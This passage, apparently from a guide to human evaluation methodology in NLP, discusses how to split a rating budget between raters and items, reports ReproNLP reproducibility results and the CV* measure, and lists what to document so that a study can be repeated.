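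The number is so high because errors in this measure don't cancel out. Suppose individual opinions about a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of K ratings then misses the true average opinion by roughly 0.8 ÷ √K points, which is 0.8 with one rater, 0.4 with four and 0.16 with 25. A miss in either direction adds to the distance, so a thousand items with one rater each still give a poor estimate of how close the model is to public opinion. In the simulation, the models also gave K responses per item, so raising K reduced the models' random variation as well as the raters'.

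When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, using more items with fewer raters per item worked better. A small error in the human average often doesn't change which model is closer.

The earlier simulation treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) challenged this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, where they resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one.

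Tracking raters made differences harder to detect. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 in a dataset on chatbot safety, and from 9 to 20 in one on toxic comments. The total number of ratings needed for the toxic comments rose from 500 to 1,000. For accuracy, where the most common human label counts as correct, one rating per comment was still best, but the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

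The safety result also shows how unusual these designs are. With 100 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect a model with 30% of its responses scrambled, as in this test, but few people would trust so small a sample to represent everything a chatbot does.

The studies disagree because they estimate different things. Riley and colleagues wanted to know which system is better on average over many documents, where a rater's random errors on single documents largely cancel. Measures such as mean absolute error assess how closely a model matches a population's opinion of each item, so that opinion must be known precisely. Card and colleagues also recommend more raters per item, but they were increasing the total number of ratings rather than dividing up a fixed total.

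Comparing leakage between System 1 and System 2 is the first kind of problem. The researcher should spend most of the budget on more questions, divide them among several raters, and have the same rater judge both hints to a question. Some hints need a second rater to check agreement. To estimate how many readers find one pun confusing, the researcher would instead need many people to rate the same hint. If 24 raters split evenly, the interval is still 31–69%.

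### Do repeat studies reach the same result?

Simulations include only the kinds of variation their designers thought of. A more direct test is to run a published study again with new raters. Laboratories in several countries have done this in the ReproHum project and report many of the results through ReproNLP, a series of shared exercises on reproducibility. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes eight new repeats of six published experiments, each on a single criterion.

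They use three main measures. One is the correlation between the systems' scores in the two studies. Another is the share of pairs of systems that come out in the same order. The third, CV*, shows how much a system's score changes relative to its size:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/4n) × s ÷ average score,

where n is the number of studies and s is their standard deviation, adjusted for small samples. Scores on a scale from 1 to 5 first become 0 to 4. For example, one system scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. These become 3.71 and 2.85, with an average of 3.28 and an adjusted standard deviation of 0.76, so CV* is 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values from there to about 30 medium, and higher values poor.

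That readability score comes from a study of questions and answers generated from children's stories. The repeat, described in *ReproHum #0031-01* (Braun, 2025), confirmed all the major claims of the original. An evaluation of scientific definitions turned out very differently. Two raters checked definitions from three systems for factual errors, and a definition counted as wrong if both raters found one.

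| Evaluation | System | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, average score from 1 to 5 | New system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| | Baseline | 4.08 | 3.14 |
| | Reference pairs | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| Definitions with an error | SVM | 16% | 57% |
| | GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| | DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The new readability raters were half a point to a full point stricter, but put all three sources in the same order. Their ratings still support a claim that the new system beats the baseline, but not that its questions are almost perfectly readable. For the definitions, only one of the three pairs of systems stayed in the same order, and the large original differences almost disappeared. The raters had at least 300 definitions to judge, so a shortage of items doesn't explain this. With only two raters in each study, one unusual rater could have had a large effect.

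Belz and colleagues also had LLMs judge the definitions, and the LLMs' ranking matched the original one. They take this as a sign that the original was closer to the truth, though they don't fault the repeat. This is fairly weak evidence because LLM judges can share errors, but it is a reason to check the definitions again.

Fluency judgments can also be hard to reproduce, although fluency seems easy to judge. In one evaluation, raters chose the more fluent of two texts or called it a tie. The first repeat, with 96 raters, gave a CV* of 34.6 against the original, which counts as poor reproducibility. Adding a second repeat lowered the CV* to 22.0, in the medium range.

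In three of the six experiments from 2025, at least one repeat contradicted the original or another repeat. Of the 26 evaluations that ReproNLP covered from 2023 to 2025, nine had a good CV*, 12 a medium one and five a poor one, counting a value of 10.5 as good. CV* can be harsh because scores may shift while the order of the systems stays the same, as in the readability study.

Evaluations with more raters tended to be more reproducible. CV* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 evaluations with seven or more raters. Simple response options also seemed to help, as seven of the nine evaluations with a CV* below 11 gave raters at most three choices. However, these evaluations differed in many other ways, including task, texts and criterion, so the pattern doesn't prove that three categories are better than five.

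Using more raters is compatible with the advice to rate more items once each. A comparison of systems depends more on the number of different raters in the study than on the number who read each text.

### What to record so that others can repeat the study

ReproHum's organisers could repeat the evaluations only because the original researchers supplied very detailed information, much of it missing from the published papers. In the first round, the organisers tried to settle every unclear detail of the original procedure. They later gave this up as impossible and reasoned that a good evaluation should be robust to small changes.

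Laboratories in the project fill in the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard questionnaire about how a human evaluation works. Version 3.0, by Belz and Thomson, includes questions about the following details, answered here for leakage in the invented study.

| Detail | Answer |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | 2 |
| Possible responses | None, partial, full |
| How raters respond | They judge each hint separately and don't choose between hints |
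| Type of quality | A feature, because a tutor may want to reveal more to a learner who is struggling |
| Form or content | Content |
| What raters compare the hint with | The question and its correct answer |

These entries let readers see whether two studies measured the same kind of thing, but repeating the invented study also requires its materials. The researcher should keep all 30 questions with their answers and explain how the questions were chosen, since the intervals depend on that. The 60 hints are also essential, because running the systems again would produce different ones and a company may withdraw a model at any time. For anyone who wants new hints, the record should include the exact model versions, prompts, settings and date.

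The record should also contain the final category definitions, the anchor examples, the practice items and the exact screens or sheets that raters saw. It should describe the raters' relevant knowledge, training and pay, and state whether they had any connection with either system.

The published ratings should include a code for each rater and the order in which that rater saw the hints. Another researcher can then measure how much the ratings varied across raters and questions, and estimate how many questions a larger study would need. Card and colleagues recommend sharing anonymous ratings for this reason, along with the analysis code. The original researcher should also save a dated analysis plan before the first rating, so that readers can tell which comparisons were planned.
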